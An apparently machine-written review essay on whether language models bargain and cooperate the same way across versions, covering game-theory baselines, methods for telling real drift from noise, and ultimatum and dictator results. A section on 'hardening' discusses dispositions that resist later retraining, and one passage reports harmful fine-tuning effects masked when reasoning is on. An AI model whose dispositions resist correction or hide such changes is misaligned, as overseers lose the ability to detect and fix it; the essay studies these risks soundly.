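# Do language models bargain and cooperate the same way from one version to the next?

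## The games, the model versions and the question of hardening

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. The best-known series are GPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Llama from Meta. Companies use these models to build agents, which are programs that give a model a goal and some tools and let it act for a person or a firm, for instance to buy supplies or negotiate a contract. Developers release new models every few months, so a firm may run the same purchasing agent, with the same instructions, on one model this year and on its successor the next. The question is whether the agent still bargains the same way after the change.

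Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, warns that an organisation could test a model as a procurement agent, find that it cooperates with suppliers, and upgrade, mistakenly assuming that the next version will too. The usual benchmarks, which score models on skills such as mathematics and coding, would not reveal the difference. Affonso also cites an experiment with AI shopping agents in which one fitness tracker, the Fitbit Inspire, took 45 per cent of purchases under Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 per cent under GPT-5.1. Those models come from different developers, but switching between two versions from the same developer could shift spending in a similar way.

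A change in bargaining behaviour may be welcome to a model's owner, for example if the old version gave away too much and the new one gives away less. If bargaining behaviour never changed, a firm could keep relying on its earlier tests, but any faults in that behaviour would also remain.

Most of the evidence comes from small games that economists have long run with human subjects. A researcher describes the rules in a prompt and asks the model for a choice. The researcher then uses many such choices to infer a disposition, a tendency to act a certain way in a class of situations.

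### The games and what theory predicts

In the ultimatum game, two players have a sum to divide, say $10. The proposer names a split, which the responder can accept or refuse. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Standard theory assumes that each player cares only about their own payoff and expects the same of the other. Such a responder would accept even one cent, and the proposer knows this, so the proposer keeps almost all of the $10. This is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, as Araujo and Uhlig explain in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), meaning that neither player's strategy relies on a threat they would not carry out, such as a threat to refuse a small offer. The smallest share a responder will accept is called the minimum acceptable offer, which in theory is the smallest coin available.

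The dictator game also has a proposer, but the receiver cannot veto the split, and theory predicts that the proposer will give nothing. The two games are most useful side by side. A proposer who offers half in the ultimatum game may only fear a refusal, whereas any gift in a one-off dictator game suggests some motive besides self-interest, as Chan, Riché and Clifton point out in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023). However, games with the same name can have different rules. In the "ultimatum game" that Chan and colleagues gave to language models, the proposer kept their share even if the responder refused, so a responder who refused gave up money without punishing anyone.

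The prisoner's dilemma is about cooperation. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Affonso's version has these payoffs, with player 1's points first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, write the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (here 5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection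 (1) and S is what a lone cooperator gets (0). They add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the highest joint total. Affonso's numbers meet it, since 6 is more than 5. A player's cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which that player cooperates.

When the same two players meet repeatedly, the prediction depends on whether they know when the game ends. Suppose they know it lasts ten rounds. In round ten, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, when cooperating wouldn't change what happens in round ten, so they defect then as well. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the first round, so the prediction is that they never cooperate. Economists call this reasoning backward induction. It applies directly to Affonso's experiments because the prompts told the models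 how many rounds they would play.

Early cooperation followed by a last-round defection need not be a mistake or a sign of goodwill. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) recall a 1982 result that cooperation for a certain number of rounds can be part of an equilibrium if each player is unsure what type of opponent they face. A selfish player may then cooperate early to keep up a good reputation and exploit it by defecting near the end.

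Backward induction cannot start without a known last round. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability w, and that both players use the grim trigger strategy, which means cooperating until the other defects once, then defecting forever. With the payoffs above, a player who keeps cooperating can expect 3/(1 − w) points in total. A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when w is one half or more. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection by both players. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experimental study with robot opponents, describes it as a common observation that a significant proportion of human subjects always defect even where grim trigger could sustain cooperation.

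A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In one example, four players start with 10 points each and can put any amount into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each player ends with 20 points if all four contribute everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. But each contributed point returns only half a point to the player who gave it, so in theory a selfish player contributes nothing. Embrey and colleagues note that with two players and an all-or-nothing choice, the game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma.

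Price negotiation is harder to predict, because selfishness alone does not determine the price. Suppose a seller will not go below $60 and a buyer will not go above $100. Any price in between is better for both than no deal, so they have $40 of gain to divide. How they divide it depends on who makes the last offer, how much each side loses from delay, and what each knows about the other's limit. If the number of offers is fixed and both know the limits, backward induction again predicts the split, because the final offer is an ultimatum game. If the two sides instead name their demands simultaneously and get them only if the demands add up to no more than the total (the Nash demand game), any division of the whole is an equilibrium. Researchers therefore tend to measure the opening offer, the final price, whether the sides reached a deal, and the concessions, meaning each move from a negotiator's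 previous offer toward the other side's position.

### What people do

Human subjects depart from most of these predictions. For the ultimatum game, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered an average of 40 per cent of the sum and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. Proposers offered a smaller share when the sum was larger, and a larger share when the subjects were inexperienced. The most common offer is an even split, according to Araujo and Uhlig. *Social preferences across different populations*, a set of meta-analyses of the ultimatum and dictator games, puts the point at which most responders refuse at 20 per cent or less. Proposers in the dictator game give less on average than the 40 per cent offered in the ultimatum game, but they still routinely give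 something.

For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Affonso gives a human cooperation rate of about 37 per cent and credits it to Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. This figure needs more care because cooperation varies a lot with the payoffs, which was the subject of Mengel's study. In one of the games that Gächter and colleagues ran, defecting on a cooperator raised a player's earnings only from 10.8 to 12, and 65 per cent of players cooperated.

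Gächter and colleagues also reproduce Mengel's regression for 73 one-shot games and games with changing partners. It predicts the cooperation rate from three indices: risk, (P − S)/P; temptation, (T − R)/T; and efficiency, (R − P)/R. Its constant is 0.370, which is the fitted rate for a game in which all three indices are zero. The 37 per cent may or may not come from this constant, which is not an average over experiments. For the table above, risk is 1, temptation 0.4 and efficiency about 0.67, and the regression gives a rate of about 31 per cent. A second regression, which Gächter and colleagues restricted to the 36 games that meet both of their conditions, gives about 26 per cent. Both fit the data loosely. It seems best to treat 37 per cent as a rough benchmark, perhaps somewhat high for these payoffs, and to read nothing into a model's rate being ten points higher or lower.

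Affonso also puts baseline cooperation in the last round of a game of known length at 10 to 20 per cent, citing Embrey and colleagues among others. In Embrey and colleagues' own data, this rate depends heavily on practice. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, and in most treatments last-round cooperation was either close to zero or soon fell to a low level. They then had 212 new subjects play thirty games in a row, each of four or eight rounds, with changing partners. Depending on the treatment, between 14 and 26 per cent cooperated in the last round of their first game, and between 0 and 9 per cent did so in the last round of their thirtieth.

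In the eight-round treatment most favourable to cooperation, the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round rose from 57 to 88 per cent over the same thirty games, so they had not simply become more selfish. They gradually adopted what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the other does, up to a certain round, and defects from then on. The 10 to 20 per cent figure therefore describes people who are fairly new to the game. They are probably the right comparison for a model that starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, although the model's training data will have included the textbook analysis, which most of the subjects presumably had not seen.

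People contribute 37.7 per cent of their points on average in public goods games, a figure Affonso takes from a 2003 meta-analysis. Price negotiation has no comparable figure because the outcome depends heavily on the limits the experimenter sets.

None of these baselines is a standard of good conduct. Gächter's student subjects also earned real money, £11.86 on average in the first study, while a model gets nothing for its points.

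### What a new version is

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but is unreliable at following instructions. Post-training, which covers everything afterwards, usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimization, which pushes it toward answers that people or other models rated more highly. It may also include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines preference optimization and reinforcement learning by turning people's ratings into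 the reward. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before they answer.

A model could acquire a bargaining disposition in pretraining or post-training. The pretraining text contains haggling, game theory lectures and a lot of moral advice, and post-training can produce a bargaining style that nobody intended. Araujo and Uhlig suspect, for example, that RLHF makes some models too generous to serve their owners' interests.

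A model version is any separately released model in a developer's series, such as GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Opus 4.6. A snapshot is a dated, fixed copy of one model, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, where the digits stand for 13 June. A developer can redirect an undated name to a newer snapshot, and an agent that calls the model by that name then runs on a different model even though its owner has changed nothing. Developers also sell models of several sizes at the same time, such as nano, mini and flagship, and a model's place in that range is its size tier. Comparing an older mini with a newer nano mixes a change of generation with a change of size.

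Developers make new versions in two ways. Sometimes they train existing weights further. The new version then belongs to the same lineage, which is a base model together with the checkpoints (saved states of the weights) that the developer trained from it in sequence. Later training starts from whatever the earlier training left in place. At other times, developers pretrain a new network from scratch. Nothing passes directly from the old weights to the new ones, though the developer may well reuse much of the data and many of the methods. Product names do not show which method was used. For example, GPT-5 Mini comes after GPT-4o Mini in OpenAI's range, but that does not mean it was trained from GPT-4o Mini's weights.

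### The hardening claim

Hardening means that a trained disposition becomes harder for later training to change. In bargaining, the claim is that once a model has learned a settled way of handling offers, threats and broken agreements, further training will change it less and less, so early choices matter more than later corrections. This could be dangerous if two governments or two large firms let AI systems handle their disputes. If each system refuses anything below its own idea of a fair share, or punishes every breach without end, they could end up in a damaging fight that both owners would have preferred to avoid. Developers can fix this once they notice it, as long as they can still retrain the systems. If the policies have hardened, they may notice too late. Hardening would therefore make it more urgent to test how well language models solve cooperation problems before anyone hands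 them such decisions. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that developers should have ways to do this, and they cite war and the failure to coordinate on climate change as examples of the harm that unresolved conflict does.

Hardening differs from lock-in, which means only that a disposition stays in place for a long time. Lock-in can happen because the weights resist change, but also because nobody is able or willing to retrain a system on which many others depend. Two versions from separate pretraining runs may bargain alike because the developer used similar data, so their similarity is little evidence of resistance to training. Testing for resistance requires following a single lineage and trying to change the disposition through training, as a later section does.

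## How to tell a change between versions from noise

Suppose a researcher gives two versions of a model the same prisoner's dilemma. The old version cooperates in 60 per cent of its decisions and the new one in 45 per cent. The new version may be less cooperative. But a language model's output is partly random, so a second run of the old version would also give a slightly different rate. Small differences in how the researcher ran the two tests can also change the rate, sometimes by far more than 15 points.

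### Setting up the comparison

Researchers should request each model by its dated snapshot name, not an undated one. They should also set the amount of reasoning explicitly for models that can reason before answering, since the default may differ between versions.

Both versions need exactly the same system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant." A developer's chat app is a poor place for the test because it adds its own system prompt, which the developer may rewrite when it changes the model. The description of the game must also be identical, including the payoffs, the number of rounds, the stated goal and the layout of earlier moves.

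Researchers often replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels such as A and B, but a model may favour one label whatever it stands for. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B tended to choose A more often when A came first, which could be a bias toward the first option or toward the letter. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) swapped the order to separate these explanations and found that the bias stayed with the letter. If A always means "cooperate", a new version with a weaker bias toward A will look less cooperative. Researchers can avoid this by having each label stand for each action equally often and listing each action first equally often.

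Such biases can differ even between models of the same generation. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used allocation choices to measure how much weight a model gives to another player's payoff. Reversing the order of the options lowered GPT-5.4-Nano's average score and raised GPT-5.4's, so the gap between the two models depended partly on the order. Many experiments don't check for this. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the labels and their order fixed in its main experiment, and lists their effect as an unresolved question.

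Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, and higher values make less likely words more common. Temperature has to be the same for both versions because it can change the average answer as well as how much the answers vary. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) found that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave more in the dictator game at higher temperatures, but Microsoft's Phi-3 14B gave less.

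In a repeated game, the model reacts to its opponent's moves, so both versions should face the same opponents. The simplest opponents are fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If each version plays a copy of itself instead, the opponent changes along with the version.

The researcher then has to turn the model's text into data. Suppose a model cooperates in 60 per cent of its readable answers, but one answer in ten is unreadable. If the scoring program counts unreadable answers as defections, the rate drops to 54 per cent, and a later version that only formats its answers better will look more cooperative. Discarding bad answers can also bias the result. Ma kept only the trials in which the model computed the payoffs correctly, which left 96 per cent of them for Llama 3.1 70B and 5 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B, and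 those 5 per cent may be unusual in other ways. It seems best to report the share of unusable answers for each version alongside the result.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested programs written by the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. An automatic judge accepted 52 per cent of the March programs and 10 per cent of the June ones. The June snapshot had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed the surrounding text, the judge accepted 52 per cent of the March programs and 70 per cent of the June ones. The code had improved, but the failure to follow the formatting instruction was also a real change.

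### Measuring the change

Let p be the cooperation rate and n the number of choices behind it. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With 100 independent choices, a rate of 60 per cent has an interval from 50 to 69 per cent, and a rate of 45 per cent has one from 36 to 55. Unlike the simplest textbook interval, it still works near the ends of the scale. If a model never cooperates in 30 one-shot games, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11 per cent, while the textbook interval has no width at all.

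There was probably a fall from 60 to 45 per cent between the versions, but it could be anything from trivial to very large, since an approximate interval for the difference runs from 1 to 29 points. The separate intervals for the two percentages overlap, but that doesn't show whether the versions differ.

Cohen's h measures the size of a difference between two rates:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

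For p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.45, with angles in radians, h is 1.772 − 1.471 = 0.30. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The formula gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100 per cent, where rates vary less by chance. A fall from 16 to 1 per cent is also 15 points, but its h is 0.62. The formula does not include the number of trials, so a large h can come from only a few trials and needs to be reported with an interval.

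These intervals assume that the choices are independent, but choices within a single game are not. If a model either cooperates in every round of a ten-round game or defects in every round, 30 games contain 300 choices but only 30 independent observations. If it cooperates in half the games, the correct interval is about 17 points either way, whereas treating all 300 choices as independent gives 6. Answers to several paraphrases of one question are not independent either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit, and cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

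Kaplan also recommends a null test, which samples the same model twice and compares the results as if they came from two versions. Any difference must be noise. Chen and colleagues did something similar with a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Two runs of the March snapshot of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8 per cent of answers, and two runs of the June snapshot disagreed on 7.0 per cent. Between the March and June snapshots, 27 per cent of answers changed, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference.

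### How much wording alone can change

A null test with one prompt cannot show whether another prompt would have given a different result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested the effect of prompt format in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Affonso's. They gave the models a persona, a short description of a character who maximizes long-term payoff and looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour. One group got it as two sentences of prose and another as a bulleted list. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose and 23.0 per cent with the list.

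Ye and colleagues also tried a table as a third persona format, three descriptions of the game and four layouts for the history of earlier rounds. For each kind of change, this table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two variants, in percentage points, with 30 games per variant:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
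| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Layout of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

These are the largest differences in each set, so they overstate the typical effect. The prose and the list were also not quite equivalent, because "while staying competitive" is a subordinate clause in the prose, whereas "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate instruction in the list. Still, few researchers would have expected this edit to change the result by 75 points.

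Much of this effect comes from self-play, because when two copies of a model play each other, one early defection can provoke another and widen the gap. Against four fixed opponents, the same edit changed GPT-5.2's cooperation less, by 27 points on average. The edit also had a larger effect in self-play on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a smaller one on DeepSeek-V3.2.

Prompts still matter in the dictator game, even though it has no opponent to amplify differences. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to divide $10 between themselves and another participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each one ten times at temperature 1.0 under each of eight system prompts, for up to 100 answers per model per system prompt. One system prompt was empty,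 three were very short, and four came from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.

Switching between the short prompts changed little, except for the French model Mixtral. DeepSeek's long system prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's had no significant effect on any of them. Einwiller and colleagues plot these shifts but don't give their size, and they also list Llama among the models that hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. In a separate test of units, Gemini gave away far more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". Each model also converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so a comparison of versions done this way would change the judge as well as the player. Kaplan notes that a judge's biases largely cancel if the same judge scores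 both sides.

Ma's study is much larger, with 10,000 trials for each of ten models. In every trial, Ma gave the model a random persona drawn from nine demographic traits and sixteen personality types. Ma also varied the stake and whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the model would meet afterwards. In half of the framings, the model could take money from the recipient as well as give it. Ma then estimated the effect of each factor on the share transferred.

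Some effects appeared in most of the ten models. The prospect of meeting the recipient raised giving in eight, and the option to take money lowered it in seven. Other effects varied within the Llama 3.1 family. A female persona raised giving in the 8B and 405B models but had no significant effect in the 70B model, and a larger stake moved giving in opposite directions in the 8B and 405B models. A researcher therefore can't measure how a wording affects one model and subtract that effect from another model's results.

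Other changes to the game description can also matter. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by 31 points compared with a business setting, across three models and four games. It reconstructed these rates from published results rather than running a new experiment. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff by a constant, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Across five models and ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, the pooled cooperation rate varied by 15 points. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found no qualitative effect from multiplying payoffs by 3 and by 10, but this range is much narrower. Language may matter too. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster with Vietnamese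 prompts than with English ones.

Some changes to a prompt's wording make little difference to the results. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found a difference of 0.007 on its measure of how close the players came to the best joint outcome. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a story about a community project, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model contributed 94.0 per cent of its tokens, compared with 93.5 per cent without the story. However, the model's contributions had little room to rise, and the paper ran the story version only once.

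Personas and social settings seem to matter more than polite rephrasing. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's advice to cooperate depends more on cues about social norms in the prompt than on the material stakes. But the "BTC" result doesn't fit this pattern, and nobody could have predicted it without running the test.

### When two wordings disagree

The following numbers are invented. A researcher tests two versions of a model under two wordings of the same game, with 1,000 independent one-shot trials in each cell:

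| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording A | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Wording B | 35% | 50% | +15 points |
| Average | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0 |

A paper that used only wording A would report that cooperation fell between versions, while one that used only wording B would report that it rose. Both would have strong statistical evidence, since each cell has a Wilson interval of about 3 points either way, but each result would hold only for the prompt tested and not for the model in general.

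The average across wordings is also misleading, because it makes the two versions look alike even though cooperation changed clearly under each wording. The versions respond differently to the wording. Version 1 cooperates 25 points more under A than under B, while version 2 cooperates 5 points less under A than under B. A firm whose purchasing agent uses something like wording A would see a real drop in cooperation.

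To tell a change between versions from noise, a researcher needs more wordings, not more trials of the same two prompts. If the change varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change over ten wordings has a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7 points, however many times the researcher runs each one. The researcher should test both versions on the same wordings, so as to calculate the change for each wording before averaging.

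Chen and colleagues found a case outside games in which most of the decline between versions appeared under one prompt wording. They asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. With an instruction to reason step by step, accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. Without it, accuracy fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 per cent. The fall was larger with the instruction because the June snapshot had largely stopped following it.

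### Other differences that look like a version effect

Even when a study tests many wordings, a difference it finds between versions may come partly from something else, most obviously model size. In Affonso's study, Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 30 points less often than its larger models. The fairest comparison is between models in the same size tier, although developers don't publish enough to show that two "minis" are the same size.

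Some models allow reasoning to be switched off, which can reveal a change that is hidden when it is on. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested for self-interested behaviour and other undesirable tendencies. With reasoning on, a model whose training set was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share of the training data rose. Kaplan used chat questions, not bargaining games, but the results are a good reason to compare versions both with and without reasoning. Comparing an old version without reasoning to a new one with it would not separate the effect of the new version from the effect of reasoning.

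The mix of opponents can greatly change a model's cooperation rate even if its strategy stays the same. Over ten rounds, for example, a player that always uses tit-for-tat cooperates 100 per cent of the time with an opponent that always cooperates, and 10 per cent with one that always defects. If it meets the two equally often, its overall rate is 55 per cent. If three-quarters of its opponents are defectors, the rate is 32.5 per cent. Researchers should therefore report results for each opponent, or at least weight the opponents the same way for both versions.

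A newer model has usually trained on more recent text, which may include the test itself. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that a model in a published experiment may be repeating known findings from its training data. A new version could then play differently because it was trained on papers about how earlier versions played. Renaming the options may not be enough to prevent this. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), calling them blue and yellow did not remove the gap between models and people. That gap may have other causes, but a model could also recognise the game from its payoffs, since Affonso, Ye and colleagues and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* all use the same 5, 3, 1 and 0. New payoffs and an unfamiliar story would make a better check.

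Finally, a model may change while its name stays the same. Chen and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023, when users had little information about when or how OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of the questions on the opinion survey in March and 22.1 per cent in June. Chen and colleagues could attribute the change to the model because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. Someone who had used only the undated name would have seen the answers change without knowing why. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

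To avoid mistaking a change in the test software for a change in the model, a researcher can run both versions in the same few days, alternate between them, and repeat part of the test at the end. Reusing last year's results for the old version is riskier, because the software may have changed since then. Once the developer withdraws the old version, though, nobody can run it again, and researchers have only its saved answers.

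## Offers and rejections in ultimatum and dictator games

How much a selfish proposer should offer in the ultimatum game depends on how likely the responder is to refuse each amount. Suppose there are 100 points to divide and the proposer expects responders to behave like this:

| Offer | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer keeps after acceptance | Proposer's average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
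| 30 | 60% | 70 | 42 |
| 40 | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

A proposer who cares only about points offers 40 out of 100, which is also the average human offer, but this depends on how often the proposer expects responders to accept each offer. If responders accepted 40 less than five-sixths of the time, offering it would earn less on average than the 50 points from an accepted even split. So a new model version could raise its offers from 40 to 50 without being more generous, simply because it expects responders to reject 40 more often.

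The dictator game helps to tell caution from generosity because the recipient cannot refuse. If a model offers 40 in the ultimatum game and gives 5 in the dictator game, most of the 40 is probably a precaution against rejection. If it gives 40 in both, it may favour fair splits or have ignored the difference in the rules. A proposer who understands the rules has no obvious reason to offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

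Refusals are easier to interpret in a one-off game, where a responder who refuses gives up money and can't gain anything later. In a repeated game, a responder may refuse in order to get a better offer in the next round.

### Experiments up to 2024

*GPT Agents in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023) reports one of the first experiments of this kind, in which pairs of gpt-3.5-turbo copies divided $100 in each of five rounds. Guo told some players to imitate a human who maximizes payoffs, thinks strategically and has social preferences, and gave others the same instructions without the social preferences. The average offer was $34.50 with social preferences and $32.00 without, both somewhat below the human average. Responders refused 31 per cent of offers with social preferences and 43 per cent without, compared with 16 per cent for people in one-off games.

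For a December 2023 revision, Guo apparently used GPT-4 and told each player to be either fair or selfish. Selfish proposers offered about $10 less than fair ones. Fair responders refused selfish proposers' offers about 18 per cent of the time, the highest rate of any pairing. That is well below the rates for gpt-3.5-turbo, but the instructions changed along with the model, so either or both could explain the difference.

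The refusals peaked in the third round, with only two in the first and one in the last. Guo had the players write down their reasoning, and all 72 explanations for third-round refusals mentioned the hope of better offers later. In the last two rounds, most responders who accepted $30 or less noted that few rounds were left. These explanations fit the pattern of the choices, though a written explanation need not show what produced a choice. The refusals look like bargaining tactics, so a high refusal rate in a repeated game is weak evidence that a model dislikes unfairness.

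Chan and colleagues tested the older GPT-3 models by asking them to advise characters in short stories. The proposer could choose a generous, an equal or a stingy split. Among models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger ones chose equal splits more often and were more likely to recommend refusing a stingy offer. Models without that training changed little with size, and Chan and colleagues conclude that instruction training plays a crucial role. The refusals are hard to compare with those in other studies, though, because the proposer in this game kept the money even when an offer was refused.

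In Chan and colleagues' data, the largest models chose equal splits less often when the prompt asked for the advice of a game theorist, and the gap between this prompt and the others grew along the text-davinci series, which ended with text-davinci-003. Without any assigned role, the models chose much as they did when prompted for a wise, an altruistic or a "tough but fair" adviser. The later models thus remained fair by default but became easier to steer away from fairness. However, after spot-checking the machine-written stories for these two games, Chan and colleagues estimated that human checkers had wrongly approved 28 per cent of them.

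In 2024, Mei, Xie, Yuan and Jackson published *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans*, which compared versions of ChatGPT with people in a set of economic games. In each round of the test, they drew one human choice and one chatbot choice at random and checked which was more common among people. A model that always makes the most common human choice passes easily, even though people make many different choices.

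In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same games on 17 models from five developers, all available in July 2024, and collected 50 valid answers per model and game. Most of the five flagship models gave $50 out of $100 in both the dictator and the ultimatum game, so the risk of refusal can't fully explain their even splits. As a responder, Llama 3.1 405B required at least $50.

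Xie and colleagues compare versions of the same model mostly by how much their answers vary. GPT-4's answers were more uniform in the January 2024 snapshot than in the June 2023 one, and as a responder it came closer to the theoretical prediction of accepting any offer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's most common answers largely stayed the same between its snapshots from those months, but its minimum acceptable offers varied less in the later one. They also found that Llama 3 8B proposed more conservatively than Llama 3 70B, a larger model of the same generation.

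They also measured how far apart any two models were, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average amount by which one model's answers would have to move to match the other's. The table lists the pairs that come closest to successive versions:

| Older model | Newer model | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 14.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2 |
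| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 11.4 |
| Mistral Large, February 2024 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 4.6 |

The two Gemini models are farther apart than any other two of the 17 models, and farther apart than any model is from the human players. The smallest distance, 4.5, is between Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, which come from different companies. So a shared product name was a poor guide to how similarly two models would play. The distances pool all the games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game about risk, so they don't show how much the offers changed. Xie and colleagues also report no null test, so some of the smaller distances may be noise.

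### Successive models in both games

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) provides the best evidence on how offers changed between versions. The researchers tested ten models on both games, including four from OpenAI and two from Google's Gemini Pro line. They took their instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India, where stakes ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000, or about 1,600 hours of local wages. They added a stake of 200,000 rupees and adapted the text for the dictator game.

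Each model answered 300 times per game and stake. The prompt stated that the player already had 493 rupees in half of these trials and nothing in the other half. Every prompt told the model to respond as if it were human. The instructions also advised the proposer to offer as little as possible, because Andersen and colleagues had wanted to see how responders treat low offers.

The paper labels two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but its list of technical names identifies them as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so those are the names used here. The table gives the average share offered at the four stakes from the original experiment, with differences calculated before rounding:

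| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 14% | 28% | +13 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 49% | 23% | −26 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 46% | 34% | −12 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 31% | 45% | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% | −6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% | +14 |

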